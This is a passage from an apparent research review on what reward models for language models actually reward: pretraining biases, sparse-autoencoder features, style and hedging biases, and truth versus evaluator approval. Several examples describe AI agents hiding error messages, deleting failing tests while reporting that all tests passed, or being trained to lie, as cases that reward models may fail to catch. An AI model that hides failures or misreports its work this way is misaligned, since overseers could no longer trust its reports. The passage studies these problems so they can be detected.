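Sparse autoencoders partly solve the problem of coordinates. If we transform both the hidden states and the dictionary directions by A, the amounts fᵢ and the products w·dᵢ stay the same, so the breakdown of the reward by dictionary feature does too. Sparsity also helps determine the features. Without it, we could mix the dictionary directions in endless ways and reconstruct the hidden states equally well. According to Yao and colleagues, a sparsity penalty on each feature reduces this freedom to reordering the features and flipping their signs.

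Geometry still affects which dictionary the autoencoder learns, because training measures reconstruction error as ordinary distance. An autoencoder trained on Ah may find different features from one trained on h unless A preserves distances. The features also depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They recommend treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that small dictionaries miss features that larger ones contain, and that features in large dictionaries can often be broken down into combinations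 of features from smaller ones.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had a feature direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The average probability of reappearing was about 0.75. Features that reappeared in nearly every run accounted for most of the autoencoders' success in reconstructing the hidden states and preserving the model's predictions. Features that almost never reappeared often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Together, however, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the space in every run.

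For a reward model, this suggests that the part of w in such a region is reproducible, but how that part is divided among individual features is not. In a system such as SARM, the list of weights one could permute depends partly on the autoencoder's seed and size.

### How far preference training moves the features

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared reward models with frozen and trainable backbones in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained on comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. They measured how often each reward model gave the right response the higher score, on held-out data from that collection and on two benchmarks with different prompts and responses.

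| Comparisons | Backbone | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Trainable | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Trainable | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |

Ten times as much data improved the trainable model by 3.3 percentage points on the held-out comparisons and didn't improve the frozen one at all. This is what we would expect if the smaller dataset was already enough to learn everything useful from the frozen features. Yang and colleagues conclude that the pretrained features alone are not sufficient. They trained the other model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to the weight matrices, so it did better with only limited freedom to change.

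It isn't clear whether the frozen model had a linear head. The main text describes it as non-linear, but an appendix says all the baseline models had linear heads. If the main text is right, the result is even less favourable to fixed features, since even a more flexible readout couldn't compensate for the features being fixed.

Training the features helps less when data is scarce. With 8,000 comparisons, the model with frozen features did better on HHH-Alignment (68.8% against 65.1%) and equally well on MT-Bench. A new head starts with random weights, so the gradients that pass back through it early in training can distort useful pretrained features. Yang and colleagues therefore proposed the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), which trains the features but constrains them by requiring the model to remain able to generate text while it learns preferences. With 400,000 comparisons, one version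 of GRM scored 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 73.4% for the ordinary trainable model.

A theoretical argument also favours fixed features in some cases. If fine-tuning changes the network's weights θ only slightly, by an amount Δ, its output f is approximately

f(θ + Δ) ≈ f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·Δ,

where ∇f(θ) lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. The change in output is then linear in a fixed set of features, namely these sensitivities. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) contains a proof that fine-tuning behaves this way under certain assumptions about the pretrained network, provided that it adds or replaces no parameters. A judge model that answers yes or no fits this condition better than a reward model with a new head.

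But this theorem gives only limited support to the linear reward class, because its feature map has one entry for every weight in the network, or billions of entries instead of the 4,096 in the last hidden state. Small changes throughout the backbone can also produce rewards that no reweighting of the original h could.

### What reward models keep from pretraining

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found that two reward models trained on the same preference data can disagree sharply if they start from different language models. The preference data therefore doesn't completely determine the reward. They studied ten highly ranked models from the public leaderboard RewardBench, all built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for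 Llama, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "freedom". But both were GRMs, whose training deliberately preserves the ability to generate text. GRMs also have a small non-linear network as their head by default, so the pair isn't a clean test of ordinary reward models with linear heads.

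Across all ten models, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variation in how similarly two models ranked the tokens. Base model and position on the RewardBench leaderboard together explained 80%, with coefficients of 0.05 for base model and 0.69 for leaderboard position. Reward models that ranked high on RewardBench therefore tended to agree with each other, and the base model made a smaller difference.

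In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the pattern more systematically. They used a standard psychological word list that separates agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "freedom") from communion (relationships with others, as in "love" and "friends"). They used ten leading reward models to rank these words as answers to 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

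For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The groups differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d between 0.40 and 0.43). Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

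The difference existed before preference training. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same split in the probabilities they assign to the words, in both their pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. A further comparison covered instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of various sizes, using differences in log-probability that gave more weight to likely tokens. In all 21 combinations, the Llama model favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to the Gemma model.

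To see how much preference data it takes to remove such a difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. The two models in each pair were trained on the same comparisons with the same settings. One pair used the Skywork dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, and the others used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback. In the Skywork run, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, and then stabilised without closing.

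The amount of data mattered more than its source. Substantially reducing the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more, which is more than the entire Skywork dataset contains. A model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma model did, and its gap with Llama remained at the largest data size tested. The public GRMs still differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their unusual training may have helped preserve the difference.

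These results partly support the view that realistic rewards are linear in features the network already has. An architecture with billions of adjustable weights could in principle represent a reward that favors agency as well as one that favors communion. But with ordinary amounts of data, the learned reward depended on the starting model. Training from a given backbone can therefore reach a much narrower class of rewards than the architecture can represent, and much of this restriction comes from pretraining.

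They don't show, however, that the features stay fixed. LoRA changed the backbone while the head was learning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of inherited features from that of inherited geometry or of the way the new head used them. Preferences also changed in response to the data. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama model came to favour words such as "families". One-word answers to questions about the best thing in the world are probably rare in preference datasets, so the comparisons do little to constrain how such answers are scored, and the pretrained backbone has more influence. Pretrained features look more like a starting point that training can change with enough data than a fixed list from which it selects.

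### What the readout reveals about the computation

A linear head does allow one exact calculation inside a finished reward model. Each layer of the backbone has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which transforms the information at each token. Both add their output to a running total, and the final hidden state is the sum of the initial token representation e and all these additions. If we treat the final normalisation step as part of w, the score is

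r = w·e + (w·a₁ + w·m₁) + (w·a₂ + w·m₂) + … + b,

where a and m are the outputs of the attention and feedforward parts of each layer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers, so its score is a sum of 65 contributions and the constant b.

Nadaf used *reward-lens* to calculate these contributions for a Skywork reward model and for ArmoRM, on about 695 pairs of responses. ArmoRM scores 19 objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt, so the library uses the average of their directions instead of a single w. For each pair, Nadaf found the depth at which the difference between the preferred and the rejected response first reached half its final size.

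| Type of comparison | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 0.68 |

A depth of 0.90 means that 90% of the network has already run. In Skywork, the feedforward parts of the last few layers made the largest contributions for nearly every pair. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model computes which response is better only at the very end.

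But Nadaf got a different ranking of the components by swapping their activity between the two responses. On a helpfulness comparison in Skywork, the last feedforward layer had the largest direct contribution, 5.6 units, but swapping its activity had almost no effect on the score. Swapping the first feedforward layer's activity changed the score by 30.3. On a correctness comparison, the largest effects came from attention in the middle layers.

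The average correlations between the two rankings (−0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM) each cover only three comparisons, one each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, so the exact values may change with more data. The six individual correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125, and none suggests that direct contributions are a good guide to causal importance.

Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy: if one late component changes, others can compensate, but later layers can't recover information that the early ones don't supply. The intervention probably adds to the contrast, because replacing the first layer's activity is close to replacing the words of the response. The depth measurement also detects information only once a layer has written it along w. A middle layer could compute that an answer is wrong and store this in a direction perpendicular to w, and the information would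 contribute nothing to the score until a later layer copied it onto w.

Steering experiments that add a direction near the end of the network have a similar limitation. In Skywork, adding the agreement direction raised the score almost perfectly linearly, which Nadaf takes as evidence that the model represents agreement linearly. But for all six directions tested, the slope was about 2.9 times the direction's cosine with w. A linear head would produce this pattern for any directions of equal length added just before it, whatever they meant. The confidence and hedging directions both raised the score, which also suggests that they share something other than the properties they are named after.

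A linear readout also does not mean that the reward weighs each property independently. Suppose an evaluator dislikes confidence only when a claim is false. As with the rubric that requires every criterion, no weights on separate entries for confidence and falsehood can reproduce this preference. If the backbone adds a third entry that is 1 only for confident falsehoods, a weight of −1 on that entry reproduces it. The head is linear in both cases, and only the backbone's output has changed. Whether a reward model can respond to the truth of a claim, its wording or an evaluator's likely opinion of it therefore depends on what the backbone computes, because the head can only scale, combine or cancel the results.

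## Three views of what the features track: the world, the text or approval

A reward model for language receives only text as input. Suppose a coding agent ends its work with "All tests passed", and the transcript contains no test output. The agent may have run the tests and seen them pass, or it may never have run them. If the transcript is the same in both cases, the reward model's hidden states and score will be the same too, however it was trained.

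A feature can therefore track the world only by inferring it from the text. If 80% of reports like this one are true, the most accurate possible feature has the value 0.8 whether the agent is honest or dishonest. It can be more accurate only when the transcript contains further evidence, such as a log of a failing test.

All features are functions of the text, and the three views disagree about which functions training produces. A world-state feature changes when the evidence points to different facts, even if evaluators would miss that evidence. A text-property feature changes with the wording, length or style, whatever the text claims. An approval feature changes with the evaluator's likely verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. If an evaluator read everything and never made a mistake, a prediction of their beliefs would match a world-state feature. The two differ because real evaluators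 overlook and misunderstand things.

### Facts as a by-product of predicting text

The case for world-state features rests on pretraining. A model can predict the next line of a test log more easily if it represents whether the code contains a bug. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that learns the distribution of its training data should come to represent the hidden variables behind that data, such as whether a claim is factual. A reward head could then use a feature the model already has.

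Some evidence suggests that such features exist. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear probes recovered correct answers from hidden states even when the model's output was wrong. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and these estimates improve with scale.

Prasad and colleagues used features of this kind as a reward. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, label claims in long answers as supported or hallucinated, and trained small probes on the hidden states of Gemma-3-12B-IT to predict the labels. When a probe flagged a claim, the policy could maintain, retract or correct it, and other probes scored the retractions and corrections. The resulting system hallucinated 58% less than the original model when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Of that reduction,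 10 percentage points came from the policy making fewer false claims, 35 from placing corrections in the text while the model was still writing, and 13 from the corrections themselves.

This is good evidence that hidden states contain enough information to predict a well-informed grader's verdicts on factual claims. But the probes were trained on those verdicts, so the experiment can't show what they would predict when the grader is wrong. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that truth probes generalise reasonably well from limited supervision, but describes the main difficulty as finding patterns that still hold on questions human evaluators can't verify.

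### Cheap cues and scarce labels

Defenders of the text view can accept that the backbone represents facts, because the reward head need not use them. Prasad and colleagues themselves warn that an expressive reward model can fit limited preference data in many different ways. Length, layout and tone are easy to compute for every response. Factual accuracy is harder to infer and decides only some comparisons. If longer, tidier answers usually win, a head can predict most labels without using accuracy.

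In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a simple rule based on length scored higher than two kinds of hidden-state probe in all 20 runs of one evaluation.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods for extracting truth from a language model pick up something else instead. They took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, and modified one of the two at random. In different experiments, they added punctuation, changed the tense, or said in the prompt that a character agreed with the solution. Accuracy fell, most of all for the features most salient to the model. Most methods also sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even when prompted about factual correctness.

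These methods had either no labels or labels only for an easier task. Preference training supplies labels, so the results show which features are easy to pick up, but not which ones a reward head will end up using. The character's agreement is also closer to approval than to style.

### The evaluator's verdict as the target

The approval view rests on the loss function, which depends on the facts only through the labellers' choices. Suppose labellers compare 1,000 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false, and mistakenly choose the false claim in 100 of them. A reward that depends only on truth does best by giving the true claim a 90% chance of being chosen in every pair, for an average loss of 0.33. A reward that also predicts which pairs the labellers will get wrong can bring the loss close to zero.

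*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. An additional output, the reporter, shares the network's internal computation and learns from human labels to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Training might produce a direct translator, which converts the network's representation of what happened into an answer, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

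On questions that the labellers judge correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss. If the labellers make any mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

Better labels could rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but Christiano and colleagues argue that training could then produce one that simulates a more careful observer. For example, a human operator could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the result, so that a simulation of an ordinary observer would get the answer wrong. A simulation of an observer who checks for every trick a human operator might think of would fit the new labels but still miss tampering that no human could understand. AI assistance would help the labellers understand more kinds of tampering, but not all of them.

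Another remedy is to favour simple reporters, but simulating a person's reasoning may be simpler than translating the network's representation into human terms. Rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the network's internal state isn't enough either. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a human simulator could earn that reward by using the state as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would consider possible.

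These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method fails, without estimating how often it would fail. They also find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way to answer, since the network has already worked out what is happening.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a reason to expect features to track approval more closely as models grow. They cite experiments in which smaller language models commonly ignored false labels in their prompts, while larger ones detected the pattern and produced more falsehoods. A more capable backbone may become better at predicting evaluators' mistakes as well as at representing the facts.

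A score can also track approval even when the model assigning it has the relevant facts. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a judge model those facts and instructs it to score a response +1 if it reinforces the user's belief, even a false one, 0 if it is neutral or politely corrects the user, and −1 if it is insulting.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators of long agent transcripts may be wrong simply because they haven't seen everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees an observation O(s) instead of the full course of events s. The evaluator forms a belief B about what happened and judges by the expected value under that belief. If the same events always produce the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns, up to a constant,

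G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′),

where G is the value the evaluator would assign with full information, and the sum runs over every course of events s′ that the evaluator considers possible. In other words, it learns how good the events look.

In their main example, an agent has to install software and can add a command that suppresses error messages. With invented values, G is 0 if the agent never tries, −2 if the installation fails with a visible error, and −4 if it fails and the agent hides the error. An evaluator who finds nothing in the log thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the agent never tried. The hidden failure therefore gets 0.25 × (−4) = −1, which is better than the −2 for the visible failure. The visible failure scores higher only if the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 50%. A reward model might be given the whole transcript,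 including the command that suppressed the error, but its labels would still come from people who hadn't seen that transcript.

Lang and Forré (2025) express this difference in terms of features in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. An outcome's true value is a weighted sum of its actual features, while the evaluator's feedback applies the same weights to the features the evaluator believes are present. One of their examples gives code four features: vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. A valid program with a security flaw has the features (1, 0, 0, 1), but an evaluator who misses the flaw judges it as (0, 0, 0, 1). If evaluators never notice any vulnerability, their feedback is compatible with any weight on that feature, including a positive one.

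Adding a program whose flaw the evaluator does notice can solve this. Suppose the evaluator gives that program −4 and the one with the missed flaw +1. The difference, −5, is the value of a vulnerability, so the correct value of the program with the missed flaw is 1 − 5 = −4. This calculation requires knowing what the evaluator believed about each program. Anyone who assumed that evaluators notice every flaw would find two programs with the same features and contradictory scores.

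Lang and Forré suggest a way to do this with language models. A developer could prompt a model to think like a typical evaluator, learn the reward weights on its hidden states, then apply those weights to the same model's hidden states without the prompt. They call this part of their proposal speculative because the prompt may change the model's outputs without giving its hidden states the evaluator's blind spots.

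Knowing the evaluator's beliefs isn't always enough to recover the reward function. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Lang and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons determine only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. A reward function can therefore give an arbitrarily high value to success with suppressed errors and still fit the feedback perfectly.

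### Crossing truth, belief and style

To find out which kind of feature a reward model uses, we need texts in which truth, belief and style vary independently. In the coding agent example, every transcript could include a complete log of several thousand lines, followed by the claim that all tests passed. The evaluators would read only the final message and the last screen of the log.

The claim is true in half of the transcripts. In the other half, a line deep in the log shows that the agent deleted a failing test. Within each half, the last screen is either clean, so that evaluators believe the claim, or full of alarming but harmless warnings, so that they don't. Each of these four combinations comes in two versions, one with a plain final message and one with a polished message that has headings and a confident tone.

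Let T be 1 if the claim is true, B 1 if evaluators believe it and S 1 if the message is polished, with each 0 otherwise. The reward is then r = w_T·T + w_B·B + w_S·S. The scores below are invented. The world view has a weight of 2 on truth, the approval view 2 on belief and the text view 2 on style, with all other weights 0. The last column mixes the three, with weights of 0.4 on truth, 1.0 on belief and 0.6 on style.

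| Claim | Evaluators | Message | World | Approval | Text | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | believe | polished | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| True | believe | plain | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| True | disbelieve | polished | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| True | disbelieve | plain | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| False | believe | polished | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| False | believe | plain | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| False | disbelieve | polished | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
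| False | disbelieve | plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

We can recover each weight by subtracting averages. In the mixed column, true claims average 1.2 and false ones 0.8, so the weight on truth is 0.4. The same calculation gives 1.0 for belief and 0.6 for style. This mixed reward model responds to truth, but it scores a polished false claim that evaluators believe (1.6) above a plainly written true claim that they also believe (1.4).

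### Why ordinary comparisons leave the weights open

In ordinary preference data, truth, belief and style tend to occur together, so they are hard to separate using comparisons, as accuracy and length were. All four reward models, like any others whose weights add up to 2, score the top row of the table 2.0 higher than the bottom row, which implies an 88% chance that the labeller prefers the top response.

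Comparisons between mismatched rows help, but it matters who labels them. Suppose the usual evaluators compare a false claim they believe with a true claim they don't believe, written in the same style, and choose the false one. The loss is 0.13 for the approval model, 0.69 for the text model and 2.13 for the world model. More comparisons of this kind labelled by the same evaluators would therefore push training towards approval. To push it towards the facts, a developer needs labels from somebody who has read the whole log.

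Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls such complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with probes. A language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned to detect either. Jayabahu tested such a probe on rival conversations, using a Gemma model trained with reinforcement learning to lie to rivals. The probe's score was how often it ranked a conversation in which the bit was 1 above one in which it was 0, so guessing would give 0.5. It scored 0.006, which means it almost always ranked them the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

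The second probe also had about twice as many training examples. Its task was much easier than inferring a fact from evidence, because the prompt stated the bit outright. But the ambiguity is real, since in a Llama model two probes both scored perfectly on new ally conversations, yet scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

When several sets of weights fit the data equally well, the training procedure determines which one the model learns, and it is usually one that mixes the features. Suppose the features are fixed, the weights start at zero, and the better response in every pair scores 1 higher on truth, belief and style. Each step of gradient descent then adds the same amount to all three weights. If labellers choose the better response 88% of the time, training ends with weights of about 0.67 each.

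If the hidden state instead represents style on a scale three times as large, each pair differs by (1, 1, 3). The weight on style grows three times as fast as the others, and each unit of that weight has three times the effect. Style then accounts for 1.64 of the final difference of 2.0, while truth and belief contribute 0.18 each. If the features that Canavan and colleagues found salient are also large in this sense, they would have a similar advantage.

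The mixture can also depend on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* treats the weights in human judgements as context-dependent, with factual accuracy counting for much more than politeness in questions that test knowledge. A linear head has the same w for every prompt, so the backbone would have to reproduce this shift by making the accuracy feature larger on such questions. Results from coding transcripts may therefore not carry over to medical advice.

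### Difficulties in building the test

Existing benchmarks use parts of this design. For chat questions, *RM-Bench* (2024) pairs a right answer with a similar one in which a language model inserted factual errors, and human annotators checked both versions. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that each answer appears in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and that the benchmark compares every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one. A reward model that relies on length or formatting does well when the right answer is longer or more formatted, and poorly when the wrong one is.

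This distinguishes reward models that track truth from those that track style, but not from those that track what annotators believe. Because annotators confirmed every error, a reward model that predicts what a careful annotator would think can do as well as one that tracks the facts.

Deliberate errors may also leave traces in the wording, so a reward model could pass a test that uses them by recognising those traces rather than by following the facts. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its factuality questions were hardest for reward models when all the wrong answers were ordinary model mistakes and none were subtle errors a model had been told to make. In the coding example, it would be safer to use transcripts in which an agent deleted a test without being told to.

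Evaluators' belief is even harder to isolate, because whatever convinces them of a claim is usually part of the text. A reward model that had only learned to reward a clean last screen would give the same results in the table as one that predicts approval. Experimenters would therefore need to make claims convincing in several unrelated ways, including some absent from the training data, and ask evaluators what they believed each time. If the reward matched those answers across all the variations, it would be hard to explain by any single property of the text.

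## What experiments show reward models respond to

Experimenters have usually varied only one or two of truth, belief and style at a time. Their results still rule out the simplest version of each view. The better recent reward models favour correct answers over incorrect ones, but the wording of an answer or the user's stated opinion often outweighs correctness.

### Features in an early reward model

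In 2024 researchers used sparse autoencoders to find out what affected the score of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. Its developers had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. The researchers trained an autoencoder on each of six layers, with about 32,000 features per layer.

The most direct way to test a feature is to remove it from the hidden states, run the rest of the network and see how the score changes. Testing 32,000 features this way would have taken too long, so the researchers first estimated each feature's effect from gradients, which measure how much the score changes per unit of the feature. They then removed the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, one at a time, using the 2,000 pairs of responses, out of about 155,000, whose scores differed the most.

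One of the features responded to the phrase "I don't know". Removing it raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. In a test with hand-written responses, "I don't know" scored lower than the irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France. The model also penalised web addresses. A response containing made-up addresses scored below the same irrelevant statement, even after the researchers removed the five features most involved. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score. For one phrasing of the answer, removing four features eliminated the increase.

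These results support the text view, since thanking someone doesn't make an answer more accurate. The penalty for "I don't know" is more ambiguous because labellers may also dislike getting no answer.

Commenters objected that GPT-J was already an old and fairly weak model, so a reward model built on a stronger one might not depend on such crude features. They also objected that the prompts were unusual. The assistant in the training data probably never thanked itself and then replied "No problem!", so the experiment may show how the model fails on strange text rather than how it judges ordinary responses. One commenter counted phrases in the training data and found many pairs in which a simple rule about web addresses would pick the wrong response, so the model may have relied on subtler properties to get those pairs right.

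### Length and hedging in newer models

Newer reward models still respond to wording, though not always in the same direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Four were recent models built on Llama or Qwen, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller type of network.

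To isolate length, they had a language model solve school mathematics problems many times and picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The language model then lengthened the correct solutions to 477 words on average. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one as often after this change as before.

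All five failed this test. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct one when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct solution less often when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the familiar preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

One of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still tended to score longer responses higher across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27. This correlation can't show whether length itself raises the score, because longer responses may contain better answers or come from prompts on which all responses score highly.

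Fein and colleagues also compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", which differ only in expressed confidence. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both versions gave the same wrong answer, all five models preferred the one without the hedge. The penalty for uncertainty in the 2024 model was therefore not unique to GPT-J.

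A good reward model should penalise hedging only when the answer is right. One experiment tested this by adding "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to the correct answer to each question and recording which version scored highest. The correlation between the highest-scoring confidence level and whether the reward model could identify the correct answer was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and almost zero for the DeBERTa model. The best models therefore reward confidence more when they can tell which answer is right, but the relationship is fairly weak.

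The reward models also had two biases unrelated to what the answers claimed. In multiple-choice questions, results varied by 2% to 28% depending on whether the correct answer was listed as A, B, C or D. The reward models also gave higher or lower rewards to the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured this by comparing the probability one language model assigned to a response with the probabilities other language models assigned to it. The correlation between this measure and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some language models it was 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in reward ranks.

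The direction of these biases differs between reward models. In a small test by Nadaf, a Skywork model scored confident responses about 2.1 standard deviations lower than unconfident ones, while ArmoRM scored them 2.4 higher. The effect of formatting also differed between the two models. Each comparison used only two pairs of responses, so the effect sizes are unreliable, and the Skywork result conflicts with the much larger experiment by Fein and colleagues on newer Skywork models. Still, finding out what a given reward model rewards requires testing that model.

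### Correcting one bias at a time

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining. For length, they averaged the final hidden states of long correct answers, subtracted the average for short correct answers and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then removed the part of each hidden state that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p·h)p.

If the reward model has a linear head, the new score is

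w·h′ = w·h − (p·h)(w·p) = (w − (w·p)p)·h.

The corrected score is the score that the original hidden states would get from a head with different weights, so the correction amounts to using another linear reward function over the same features. How well it works shows how much of a bias can be removed by changing the weights.

In the earlier example with weights (0.8, −0.5, 1.0), suppose the first entry of the hidden state measures length, so that p = (1, 0, 0). The new weights are (0, −0.5, 1.0). The difference between response A's score and response B's falls from 1.0 to 0.2, and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A falls from 73% to 55%. If the first entry also carried some information about accuracy, the correction removes that information from the score too.

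The method worked fairly well for length, hedging and the position of the answer. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy on that benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and didn't change after the hedging correction.

After the hedging correction, every model scored the direct version higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged version higher on questions where it had ranked them incorrectly. The hidden states evidently contained information about how likely an answer was to be right, but a general penalty for hedging had largely masked its effect on the score.

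Removing too much of a direction can destroy useful information. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for stated confidence from Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation between the confidence it rewarded and its correctness fell from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing half as much left the correlation unchanged. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. The same correction can therefore remove mostly bias in one model and mostly useful information in another.

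Even a successful correction to the reward can have unwanted effects on the policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting a penalty for length:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. As the penalty increased, the policy changed as follows.

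| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended trivia questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The responses got shorter, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate. Its stated confidence became a worse guide to correctness, as the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same throughout, so a test using only those would have missed the problem.

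One likely reason is that hedges make responses longer. At λ = 8, a ten-token hedge lowers the score by 0.8 points, in addition to whatever the reward model subtracts for sounding unsure. A policy can avoid both penalties by stating its guesses as facts.

Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, and they prove that scoring a fixed set of responses can't reliably detect it. They construct four cases that differ only in the policy at the start of training, with the same reward model, correction, true reward and test responses. In the first case, the correction works as intended. In the second, it improves the policy but also changes another bias. In the third, it replaces one bias with another without improving the policy, and in the fourth, it makes the policy worse. The test results are identical in all four cases because the policy goes on to produce responses that the test doesn't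 contain. The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out substitution.

They also tested an existing method that estimates how reward varies with length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. It lowered the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled responses to different prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, all four newer reward models then penalised length, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. The correlation within a prompt matters more for training, since only differences between responses to the same prompt affect what the best policy does.

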